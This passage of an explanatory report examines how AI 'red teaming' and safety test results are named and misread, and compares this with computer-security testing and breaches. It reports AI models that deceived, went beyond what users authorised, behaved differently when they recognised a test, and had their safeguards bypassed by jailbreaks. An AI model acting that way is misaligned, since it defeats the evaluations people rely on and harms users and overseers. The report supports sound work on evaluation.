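His explanation also covers only differences in depth. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy tests were neither shallow nor dishonest, but someone who heard only that the institute had "red-teamed" GPT-6.2 Astra might still conclude that its safeguards had held, when they were off during the tests. Good work can mislead as easily as bad work, and more honesty from the testers wouldn't help, because they already said what they had done.

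### The Safety Index

The name isn't the whole problem, because a recent measurement that goes by another name has the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

The score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with the refusal rate weighted more heavily. Including the harmless requests is sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. But very different models can get the same score. Suppose the refusal rate made up 70% of it. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.6. A model that refused 89% and answered 91% would also score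 89.6, although it complied with more than five times as many harmful requests.

Artificial Analysis deliberately limits the index to a narrow set of harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context matters a great deal. It is open about these limits and calls the index a starting point. It also explains that it tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters. This fairly imitates what an attacker could do, but it means that a score can reflect a whole set of protections for one model and only the trained refusals for another.

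It would be hard to accuse the company of hiding shallow work. But "safety" implies even more than "red teaming" does, and the index is meant to help decision-makers choose a model. The top model is the one that best balances refusing and answering on these requests, but someone who sees only the ranking could reasonably think it is the least dangerous. A high score doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or how it behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Artificial Analysis introduces the index by mentioning recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but this version doesn't measure that behaviour.

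So replacing "red teaming" with another broad word would probably achieve very little. "Refusal index" would be duller and harder to misread.

### Tests that changed a decision

All six early exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release a model. The developers may have fixed enough to make release reasonable, or they may never have seriously considered stopping. Feffer and colleagues note that a company's own testers have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers who might recommend it usually lack the power to block one. The sample is also biased, because a company that quietly drops a model has little reason to publish a report on its testing.

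Outside research had little visible effect either. Feffer and colleagues found that weaknesses described in academic papers mostly persisted after researchers told the companies about them. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers got it to reveal training data, but not until they published their paper, 90 days after first notifying the company.

This has changed. When OpenAI couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it slowed the release and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

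Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

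Testing has now stopped at least one release. But the tests that did so were alignment tests, which look at what a model does by itself during a task. They don't require anyone to attack the model, so they fit none of the four activities well. The term "red teaming" has begun to cover them too. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has an "alignment red team", and Jackson (2026) quotes its leader in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

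The word "scrapped" also overstates the decision. OpenAI abandoned one trained version, and Jackson reports that the company will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults.

These cases are poor support for the premise that misreading changes decisions. OpenAI acted on the results of specific tests, and its staff knew what those tests had measured. Better support would be a buyer or official who relied on the word "red-teamed" and would have chosen differently after reading a description of the test. The closest evidence is individual reports that people took as proof of safety. Feffer and colleagues argue that talk of red teaming does more to reassure regulators than to solve anything, but they based this on published exercises, research papers and comments to NIST, not on regulators' decisions.

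Some evidence suggests that people will endorse red teaming without agreeing on what it is. In a survey by Schuett and others, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that labs trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Those respondents could have had different tests in mind.

The stakes would be higher if someone other than the developer made these decisions. Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should have the final say, because each has strong financial reasons to release its best model before its rivals do. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Government officials would then depend heavily on other people's test reports, unless they had the resources to repeat the tests themselves.

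## Test reports that were taken as proof of safety

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote in February 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It added that it gave companies feedback without any warranty of accuracy and was not responsible for their decisions to release a model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). So a company that announces "government experts tested our model" may be telling the truth about an evaluation that had no pass or fail result.

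Showing that someone misread a test requires records of both what the testers said about their result and what a company, official or newspaper then said about it. Many people have warned that such misreadings could happen, but cases with both records are much harder to find.

### What evaluators say about their own work

The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute would not certify models because it thought the science was too young to give confident assurances that a particular system is safe. Its quickest tests are automated and take a few days, and it describes their accuracy as low. Its most thorough tests take several weeks and are kept for models that gave worrying results earlier or that seem much more capable than their predecessors. Even expert red teaming, which goes deeper than automated tests, usually covers each scenario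 only once.

The institute also uses "red teaming" for two of the four activities, having experts test a model's capabilities and try to break its safeguards. Someone who hears that the institute red-teamed a model therefore can't tell whether the experts were looking for dangerous knowledge, weak protections or both. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out.

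Yet the institute also wants people to have some confidence in testing. *Early lessons* lists independent verification of companies' safety claims among the benefits of outside evaluations. OpenAI similarly writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that such evaluations "help validate safety claims" and that it hopes to foster trust. These statements are compatible with the institute's refusal to certify, because an outside test can expose a false claim without proving a true one. But a reader who sees "validate" but not the disclaimer could easily take the tests as proof of safety.

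Evaluators' independence has limits too. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do by themselves, conducts some of its evaluations in partnership with the models' developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on companies choosing to cooperate with outside evaluators. It also describes a newer difficulty, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would elsewhere. An evaluator can report such a test's results honestly and still be wrong about how the model will behave after release.

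Some readers do interpret the evaluations correctly. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, told its readers that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label a system "safe" or "unsafe", and described them as early warnings of potential harm.

### GPT-4 and the word "audit"

METR was part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4. Its testers were doing capability discovery, to find out whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI reported the preliminary finding that the model was ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI also disclosed that the testers couldn't train the model further, and that they never had the final version, which was better in some ways that mattered for the tasks.

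In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He said that before releasing any AI system, the company tests it extensively and brings in outside experts for audits, according to the summary in GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. He then described the months of work that had gone into GPT-4.

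METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024) that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". It called its tests of those models informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform the decision to release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

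The word "audit" is misleading here. A financial auditor has to give an opinion that shareholders can read, and can refuse to approve the accounts. METR could do neither with GPT-4. A senator who heard "audits" might reasonably have assumed that an outside body had been free to object in public.

Altman did not name METR in that summary and may have been thinking of other experts. METR's post is stronger evidence than his testimony, because METR wrote it in response to existing confusion about whether it was an auditor. Some people had therefore taken its tests for more than they were, but METR did not identify them or describe anything they had done because of the mistake.

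### Tested by two governments

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company said in the launch announcement that the US and UK AI safety institutes had jointly tested the model before release, but did not give their results. It also said that its own evaluation for catastrophic risks supported keeping the model under its existing safety standard.

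The institutes published their joint report four weeks later. They had tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, and in most cases these got the model to give answers it should have withheld. The British institute also used jailbreaks it had developed privately, and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

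Anthropic's announcement was accurate, and its sentence about the institutes would also have been true if every jailbreak had failed. But a customer who assumed the safeguards worked because two governments were involved would have been wrong. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave out the results, since the institutes had not yet published them. It could still have named the kinds of test or said that the results were coming.

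This case shows how a reader could be misled, but not that anyone was. Anthropic did not claim that the institutes had approved the model.

### The White House's promises in 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including internal and external red teaming of new models. The commitments described evaluations, including red teaming, as an open area of scientific inquiry that needed more work. But the White House fact sheet listed the testing under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public".

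Similarly, in its fact sheet on the executive order that October, the White House promised that NIST would set "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing to ensure safety before public release". The order itself only directed NIST to establish guidelines so that developers could run red-teaming tests "to enable deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy systems". Testing may enable a safe release but can't ensure one, because a developer can test a model thoroughly, find that it is dangerous and release it anyway.

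The fact sheet's stronger wording then spread. In the Fortune newsletter *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, Lazzaro (2024) quotes the fact sheet's sentence as part of what Biden ordered. She also says lawmakers were rallying around red teaming as a way to ensure that powerful models are developed safely. Her main point, a sensible one, was that people talked a lot about red-team results and much less about how testers got them.

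These statements exaggerate what testing can do, but they don't misread a particular result, because the promised tests hadn't happened yet. An official who believed the fact sheets would have expected a standard that models had to pass, but neither the commitments nor the order set one.

### "Safer than its predecessor"

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". An eval, or evaluation, is a set of test inputs with a way of scoring the replies. The company adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that good evaluations are hard to build.

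Anthropic's definition of a safety evaluation covers whether the model does the right thing with a given input, and how serious the harm would be if it doesn't, but not specific capabilities. A company could therefore correctly report that a model is safer while its capability tests show that it has become more dangerous if someone misuses it. Most people would take "safer" to mean that the model is less likely to cause harm overall.

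Suppose an old model answers 10 of 100 requests for help with a weapon and gets the chemistry wrong every time. Its successor answers only two, but gets both right. An evaluation that counted bad answers would make the successor look five times safer, even though only the successor gave usable help. An evaluation that also scored severity, as Anthropic recommends, might catch this if the people or program doing the scoring could recognise correct chemistry.

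Anthropic deserves credit for writing the definition down, but it did so in an engineering article about test design that few readers of launch announcements will see.

### When a failure becomes a verdict on AI

A failed test can also mislead. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four chatbots. The title of their report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, makes clear that people did the planning with the chatbots' help.

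Gliha and Freeman (2026) covered the findings for Scripps News in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. They correctly explained in their summary that investigators could bypass safeguards on four major platforms, but the headline leaves out both the investigators and the safeguards. Someone who read only the headline could think that GAO had measured what AI can do by itself, and that the result applied to all generative AI.

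The headline is still defensible, because one example is enough to show that something "can" happen. But the example doesn't show that every chatbot would give the same help, that an attacker would usually succeed, or that the products are unsafe for the people who use them to write emails. Gliha and Freeman's headline doesn't include any of these claims, but it gives readers no reason to rule them out.

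A GAO official also claimed somewhat more than the tests showed. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is "a growing risk to our nation", according to ABC News. The tests support the first claim but can't show that the risk is growing, because GAO tested each platform only once and had no earlier results for comparison. The risk may well be growing, and ABC mentions attackers who used AI to plan shootings in Florida and Canada, but that evidence is separate from the tests.

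### How much misreading there was

Of the five cases, only the METR case has good evidence that people believed something false about a test. The others are an announcement without results, an exaggerated promise, a company's own definition of "safer", and a headline that is true but easy to misunderstand. None of the five shows anyone approving, buying or regulating a model because of a misreading.

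TIME reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and many other researchers feared that lawmakers and executives were relying on safety tests that didn't exist yet. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares AI evaluations to laboratory experiments and recommends asking what the testers measured and which claims those measurements support. Both warnings are sensible, but neither is a documented case of someone making the mistake.

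Public statements are also poor evidence of whether anyone relied on these claims. A hospital that bought an assistant because the vendor called it "red-teamed" would have no reason to publish why it did so, and might never learn that it had misunderstood the term. Purchasing records and regulators' internal memos would be much better evidence. Until somebody studies them, the fairest conclusion is that loose wording is common and its effect on decisions is unknown.

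### What would satisfy the rules

Laws and pledges can turn loose wording into a requirement, because a company only has to do what the text calls for. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and their developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, covers large developers of advanced models. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act covers a wider range of AI systems. The Paris Call of November 2026 is a pledge by governments and companies.

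| Text | What it calls for | Which activities would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | A safeguard test, possibly run as an automated attack, fits "adversarial testing"; capability discovery fits the broader "model evaluation" |
| EU code of practice | Tests of dangerous abilities, robust safeguards and risk levels set in advance | Capability discovery, safeguard tests and severity ratings together |
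| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the developer assesses severe risks and the protections against them | The same three, but the developer chooses the methods |
| Texas act | Testing that uncovers a violation, as one possible defence | Any test that finds the violation |
| Paris Call | "Rigorous internal red-teaming", and outside evaluation under some conditions | Arguably capability discovery, a safeguard test or an automated attack alone |

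Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The testing must aim to identify and reduce those risks, so a test for rude replies wouldn't be enough. An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing but doesn't distinguish between searching for dangerous abilities and attacking safeguards. A developer could plausibly meet the adversarial testing requirement with a large automated attack, though the whole evaluation must also follow standardised, state-of-the-art methods.

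The code of practice is much more precise. It treats red teaming as one method among several, alongside question sets, studies of how much a model helps people, and other tests. Developers who sign it have to try to elicit a model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could, and to make safeguards robust against jailbreaks and further training. Scanning only the public product for jailbreaks would clearly not be enough. The code also calls for outside evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

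California's law avoids much of the confusion over the term "red teaming" because it focuses on what developers need to know. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how they use third parties to assess both the risks and the protections. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a new model, these developers must also publish summaries of their assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply without using outside evaluators, but it would have to disclose that.

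The Texas law, by contrast, gives a company accused of breaking it a defence if the company discovered the violation itself, for example through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The law doesn't define either term. A cheap scan would count if it found the violation, but months of expert work that found nothing would not help the company under this provision. This unusual rule encourages companies to look for problems, but customers can't use it to judge how thoroughly a company looked.

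The Paris Call is the vaguest of the five. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but the same sentence limits this to "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a developer could keep its current arrangements with outside evaluators or, if it has none, argue that outside evaluation isn't appropriate yet.

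The commitment to red teaming is even weaker. Developers only "recognize the importance" of internal governance that includes rigorous internal red teaming, and the declaration doesn't define the term or specify what should happen if the red team finds something serious. Elsewhere the signatories jointly commit to strict compliance with safety standards and to credible third-party evaluation, this time without "where appropriate". Their stated purpose is to foster trust and enable wider adoption. That is reasonable if the results are good, but bad results should also be able to reduce trust and delay adoption.

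*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the pledge lacks a means of enforcement. The pledge could still help readers, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols and stress test results. If the protocols record which version the testers used and whether its safeguards were on, readers could tell a capability result from a safeguard result without relying on the test's name.

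## What computer security learned about naming its tests

Years before anyone red-teamed a chatbot, buyers of computer security tests had similar trouble with names, and some paid for one kind of test when they needed another. The field has since settled much of its vocabulary, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes red teaming in cybersecurity as "relatively mature and well-understood", unlike its AI counterpart. But clearer names solved only part of the problem, and thieves still robbed companies that had recently passed an official assessment.

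### Five ways to check a computer system

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defined the basic techniques for US government agencies. In a vulnerability scan, a program checks the machines on a network against a database of known flaws, such as missing patches and unsafe settings. Scans are quick, but they raise many false alarms and rate each flaw separately. An attacker can break in by combining several flaws that were each rated low risk, so the ratings can leave the assessor "falsely confident".

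In a penetration test, testers try to exploit the flaws, usually by combining several. This confirms which flaws are real and shows how far an intruder could get.

A red team exercise also tests the defenders. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets rules for such exercises at banks and other financial firms. According to the framework, penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation, while a red team test imitates a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. The security staff don't know the test is happening. Scarfone and colleagues call this covert testing and warn that it misses many vulnerabilities, because the testers normally take the easiest way in and don't try to list the others.

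A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. An audit, which sounds less impressive than an attack, checks systems, settings and records against written requirements. Scarfone and colleagues think reviewing documents and settings is more likely than hands-on testing to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration.

| | Goal | Scope | Do the defenders know? | Typical duration | What a clean result supports |
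|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Find known flaws | The machines scanned | Usually | Seconds to minutes per machine | The scanner recognised no known flaw on those machines that day |
| Penetration test | Exploit flaws to get past protections | An agreed set of systems | Usually, but not always | Days or weeks | Testers with that skill, time and access found no way in |
| Red team exercise | See whether the organisation can stop, notice and handle a realistic attack | The people, procedures and technology behind important functions | No, except for a small group | At least 12 weeks of active testing under the ECB's rules | This team did not reach its targets in these scenarios |
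| Bug bounty | Get outsiders to report flaws | The systems named in the offer | They know about the offer, but not who is looking or when | Often open-ended | Nobody reported a flaw that qualified, though perhaps few people looked |
| Audit | Check compliance with written requirements | Whatever the requirements cover | Yes | Often weeks, repeated yearly | The assessor found the requirements met in the parts examined, on that date |

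Passing a longer or more expensive test doesn't remove the need for a cheaper one. A company could stop a red team and still have dozens of unpatched machines that the team's scenarios never reached. Conversely, a company could pass every scan even though its receptionist gives out passwords over the phone.

### When a scan passes for a penetration test

Companies that process card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which requires both vulnerability scans and penetration tests. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, published guidance on the penetration testing requirement in 2008. In its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), the council wrote that the difference between vulnerability scans and penetration tests "still causes confusion within the industry".

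Penetration testers usually start with a vulnerability scan, and both tests end with a report on vulnerabilities, so a buyer who isn't a specialist may not be able to tell which one a supplier has delivered. The supplier has a strong incentive to deliver the scan, which is cheaper because a penetration test can take skilled people weeks. SecurityMetrics' *Updates to Vulnerability Scanning Requirements for PCI Requirement 11*, a security vendor's blog post, describes the tests as "often confused for the same service" and says that business owners buy one when they need the other. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how often suppliers deliberately sold scans as penetration tests and how often customers ordered the wrong test.

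The early rules made this worse. Tenable's *Committing to the 12-Step Program of PCI DSS* describes the penetration testing requirement as "quite vague" before version 3 of the standard, which came out in November 2013. Version 3 required a documented method based on industry-accepted approaches. The tests had to cover the systems holding card data and be run from both inside and outside the network.

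The 2015 guidance added that companies must run scans at least every quarter and penetration tests at least once a year, and repeat both after significant changes. A penetration test must cover the entire boundary around the systems that handle card data, and other critical systems that could affect their security. Testing only from inside that boundary isn't enough. If a company relies on keeping its card systems separate from the rest of its network, the testers should check that the separation works.

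The council also requires an approved vendor to scan systems that face the internet. According to Young, in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a company passes the scan only after fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity score above 3.9. The penetration test has no equivalent pass mark, and Young stresses that it complements scans but doesn't replace them.

These details matter because even an agreed name doesn't fully specify a test. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares the card industry's rules with those of FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. FedRAMP requires monthly rather than quarterly scans and specifies separate scanners for networks, databases and web applications. "We scan regularly, as the rules require" would describe quite different amounts of work under the two programmes.

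Defining a test doesn't ensure that companies carry it out. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Council Publishes Guidance on Penetration Testing* (2015) cites a Verizon report in which security testing was the only area of the PCI standard where compliance had fallen over the previous year. A stricter definition can lower compliance, because work that used to count no longer does.

### A red team test with no pass mark

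The ECB's TIBER-EU framework is even more specific. The firm and a supervising authority agree on which important functions to test. Threat intelligence specialists then study who might attack the firm and write at least three attack scenarios. Together, the scenarios must cover threats to the availability of services, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. The red team then tries to reach agreed targets, called flags, on the firm's live systems.

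If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next stage. The ECB allows this because real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law. The firm has to log each leg-up, so a reader of the full report can tell which access the testers gained on their own. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders write separate reports and replay the attack together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix what went wrong.

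The ECB says the test has no "pass or fail" result. Afterward, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the framework's core requirements. The attestation must include the dates, the length of the active testing, the functions in scope and any of those that the team did not test. It doesn't have to include whether the red team reached its flags, so a bank whose red team reached every flag could get the same attestation as one whose red team reached none. The ECB also describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

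The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that European law requires financial firms identified by the authorities to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, and that the ECB has adopted its red teaming framework for this purpose. So the law calls the exercise a penetration test, although the ECB's own framework explains at length why a penetration test is not enough. The mismatch probably does little harm because the rules specify who does the testing, for how long and on what, which suggests that the required content matters more than the name.

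Detailed requirements can make qualified testers hard to find. *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, quotes feedback that the requirements for testers were "mostly deemed too strict" given how few were available. It also cites a May 2026 Bank of Italy paper that found a shortage of skilled professionals in Italy and a concentrated market. An AI rule that required months of work by experts in both virology and jailbreaking could easily run into a similar shortage.

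### Heartland, certified with intruders inside

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for more than 250,000 businesses, announced in January 2009 that hackers had stolen card data from its network. The company's certification under the card standard dated from April 2008, a spokesman told CU Times in *Heartland Still Does Not Know How Many Card Accounts* (2009).

*Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives chief executive Robert Carr's account of the breach at his company. In late 2007, attackers used an old flaw in a web form to break into the corporate network, which was separate from the network that processed payments. They spent almost six months looking for a way into the payment network, then installed software that copied the card details passing through it.

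Annual audits had missed the flaw, and assessors had certified Heartland several times while it was there. If Carr's dates are right, intruders were already in the corporate network when the company passed its assessment in April 2008.

Heartland and Visa disagreed about what this meant. Carr said the company was certified as compliant at the time of the breach. *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009) reports that Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies until it passed again. In a statement quoted by Dissent (2009) in *Pointer*, Visa said investigations of past breaches had found no company that was fully compliant when it was breached. Heartland announced on 1 May 2009 that it was compliant again, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009).

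Visa's claim may be true, but it is weak support for the standard. Investigators search a company thoroughly after a breach, and in a large company they will probably find some requirement that it didn't meet. If every breached company is found noncompliant, no breach can count against the standard. And if Visa was right about Heartland, the certificate was a poor guide to the company's security within months of the assessment.

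Even full compliance might not have prevented the breach. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out that the standard did not require companies to encrypt card data inside a private network, and called this its "dirty little secret" (Dissent, 2009, *Heartland breach raises questions about PCI standard's effectiveness*). A company could therefore comply and still send readable card numbers across its own network, where software like the thieves' could copy them.

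Carr had an obvious interest in defending his company, but he seems right that auditors should have a wide enough scope to notice when attackers could reach the payment network through another network.

### Target, certified two months before

Four years later, the retailer Target suffered a similar breach. Its chief financial officer told the US Senate that the company had passed its card industry assessment in September 2013. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), attackers got into Target's network on 12 November and had infected most of its cash registers by the end of the month. They stole the details of about 40 million cards. Target didn't learn of the breach until the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

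The attackers reportedly got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which used Target's network for billing and managing projects. The standard required an extra login check for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system wasn't technically part of a payment network. The attackers then seem to have moved into more sensitive areas. Target's security software raised several alarms, but its staff did not act on them.

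The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation, so parts of this account are uncertain. Later evidence supports the claim that Target's network was poorly divided. The company hired testers from Verizon days after the breach, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained their report. Once inside the network, the testers found nothing to stop an attacker from taking control of every cash register in every store. If that was already true in September, the assessors either missed it or weren't asked to look.

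Two breaches can't show how well certification works in general. That would take a comparison of breach rates at similar companies with and without it. But neither breach seems to have happened because someone confused a scan with a penetration test, so better names alone would probably not have prevented them. At both companies, the attackers entered through a less protected network and then crossed into the one that handled payments. In its 2015 guidance, the council tells testers to check for this kind of crossing. That improved the minimum content of a test, but it came too late for Heartland and Target, and it wouldn't have made Target's staff respond to an alarm.

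### Is AI red teaming a branch of security?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, so that testers don't have to reinvent methods that computer security developed over decades. Most of these researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and one of them, Feffer, led the earlier study of six AI exercises.

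One study compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, using an earlier review by the same researchers that sorted the work by stage. A security engagement normally starts with pre-engagement, an agreement on goals and rules. The team then scans the target, analyses its vulnerabilities and exploits some of them.

| | 99 AI papers | 69 security papers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, scanning and vulnerability analysis | None reported these stages | Better covered |
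| Exploiting ordinary software | None | Covered |
| Exploiting an AI component | All | None |

The AI researchers went straight to attacking models, a step the security researchers never took. A company whose AI assistant can read customers' files needs both kinds of test, but neither group's papers describe the two together.

The zeros come from published papers, which are a poor sample of what companies do, since an academic who wants to publish a new jailbreak has little reason to negotiate rules with a client. Anthropic's biosecurity testing in 2023, for example, began with a threat model, which is a form of planning. The stages also come from security, so the comparison may undercount AI work that does something similar under another name. The comparison is still good evidence that published research pays little attention to who would attack, why, and whether they would have an easier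 route.

Sinha and colleagues also want AI testers to adopt rules of engagement from computer security, a written agreement on what the team may do, what it will report and to whom. They think developers should coordinate better. After OpenAI fixed the leak of training data from ChatGPT, Google released models with the same weakness.

Some people think AI is too different from software for this approach. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They also worry that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

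Sinha and colleagues reply that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. An attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in the model or the login page. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, so somebody has to test the whole system.

This is a strong argument for joint testing of products, but it is much less convincing for capability discovery. Testers who want to know whether a model can help design a pathogen aren't trying to break into anything, and a perfectly secure product could still contain a model that can. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this, noting that security teams have traditionally worried about harm to the organisation that owns the system, while AI can harm other people. They recommend consulting virologists, chemists or psychologists about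 such harms. They also describe AI flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the vulnerabilities are the same in kind.

### What carries over to AI

Computer security's practice of defining the minimum work that a test's name requires would also suit AI. AI buyers already face something like the old confusion between scans and penetration tests. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* tells them to expect prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full system, all sold as "AI red teaming". A buyer who asks only for a red team has no reason to assume that the cheapest offer includes the same work as the most expensive.

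The card industry's rule about retesting after significant changes also makes sense for AI, as do the ECB's lists of untested functions and logs of leg-ups. In the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, the misconfigured router accidentally gave the models a leg-up, which the institute disclosed. The breaches at Heartland and Target show why a test's scope matters. A developer that tests its chatbot thoroughly may still leave an opening in the tools and outside accounts connected to it.

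Retesting a fix is harder to carry over from computer security to AI. After a company fixes an ordinary software flaw, testers repeat the attack that worked before. If it fails, they can usually be confident that this attack no longer works, because the same input normally produces the same result. Some software flaws are exceptions, such as those that depend on split-second timing. But language models routinely give different responses to the same input, so a jailbreak that fails once can work later against an unchanged model.

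Suppose a jailbreak works in 5% of attempts. The developer retrains the model, and testers then try the same jailbreak 20 times without success. If the retraining had no effect and the attempts are independent, there was a 36% chance of this result (0.95^20). The testers would need 59 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the problem might remain, because if the retraining had only halved the jailbreak's success rate, 59 attempts would all fail about 22% of the time.

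Many flaws in AI models also have no known complete fix, whereas programmers can often repair a security hole with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have made little progress in more than a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Security has a few problems like this too. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder and add other layers of protection.

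Sinha and colleagues recommend treating such a weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. If a jailbreak no longer works when retested, that shows at most that the developer blocked that jailbreak. The card industry's rule for scans of internet-facing systems would be hard to copy, because it depends on companies being able to fix every vulnerability above a certain score. Probably no current model would pass if a regulator required developers to eliminate jailbreaks as a class. If the regulator required them only to block a published list, a model could pass and still be vulnerable to a reworded version of a listed jailbreak.

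Finally, people disagree about whether some outputs, such as borderline hate speech, are failures at all. For this sort of reason, Singh and colleagues think technical stress-testing is not enough and want the public to have a larger part in judging AI harms. In such cases, a model can pass a retest with exactly the same answers as before because somebody changed the grading instructions.

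## Proposals for splitting the term and reporting each test

Since 2024, companies, researchers and a US agency have published at least five lists that divide AI red teaming into kinds. The lists hardly match, because one sorts tests by their purpose, another by what the testers attack and another by who the testers are. None of the five has a separate category for severity rating. Other reformers would keep the term and have every report state the same facts about a test, or have an outside body grade or certify the work.

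### Five ways to divide the work

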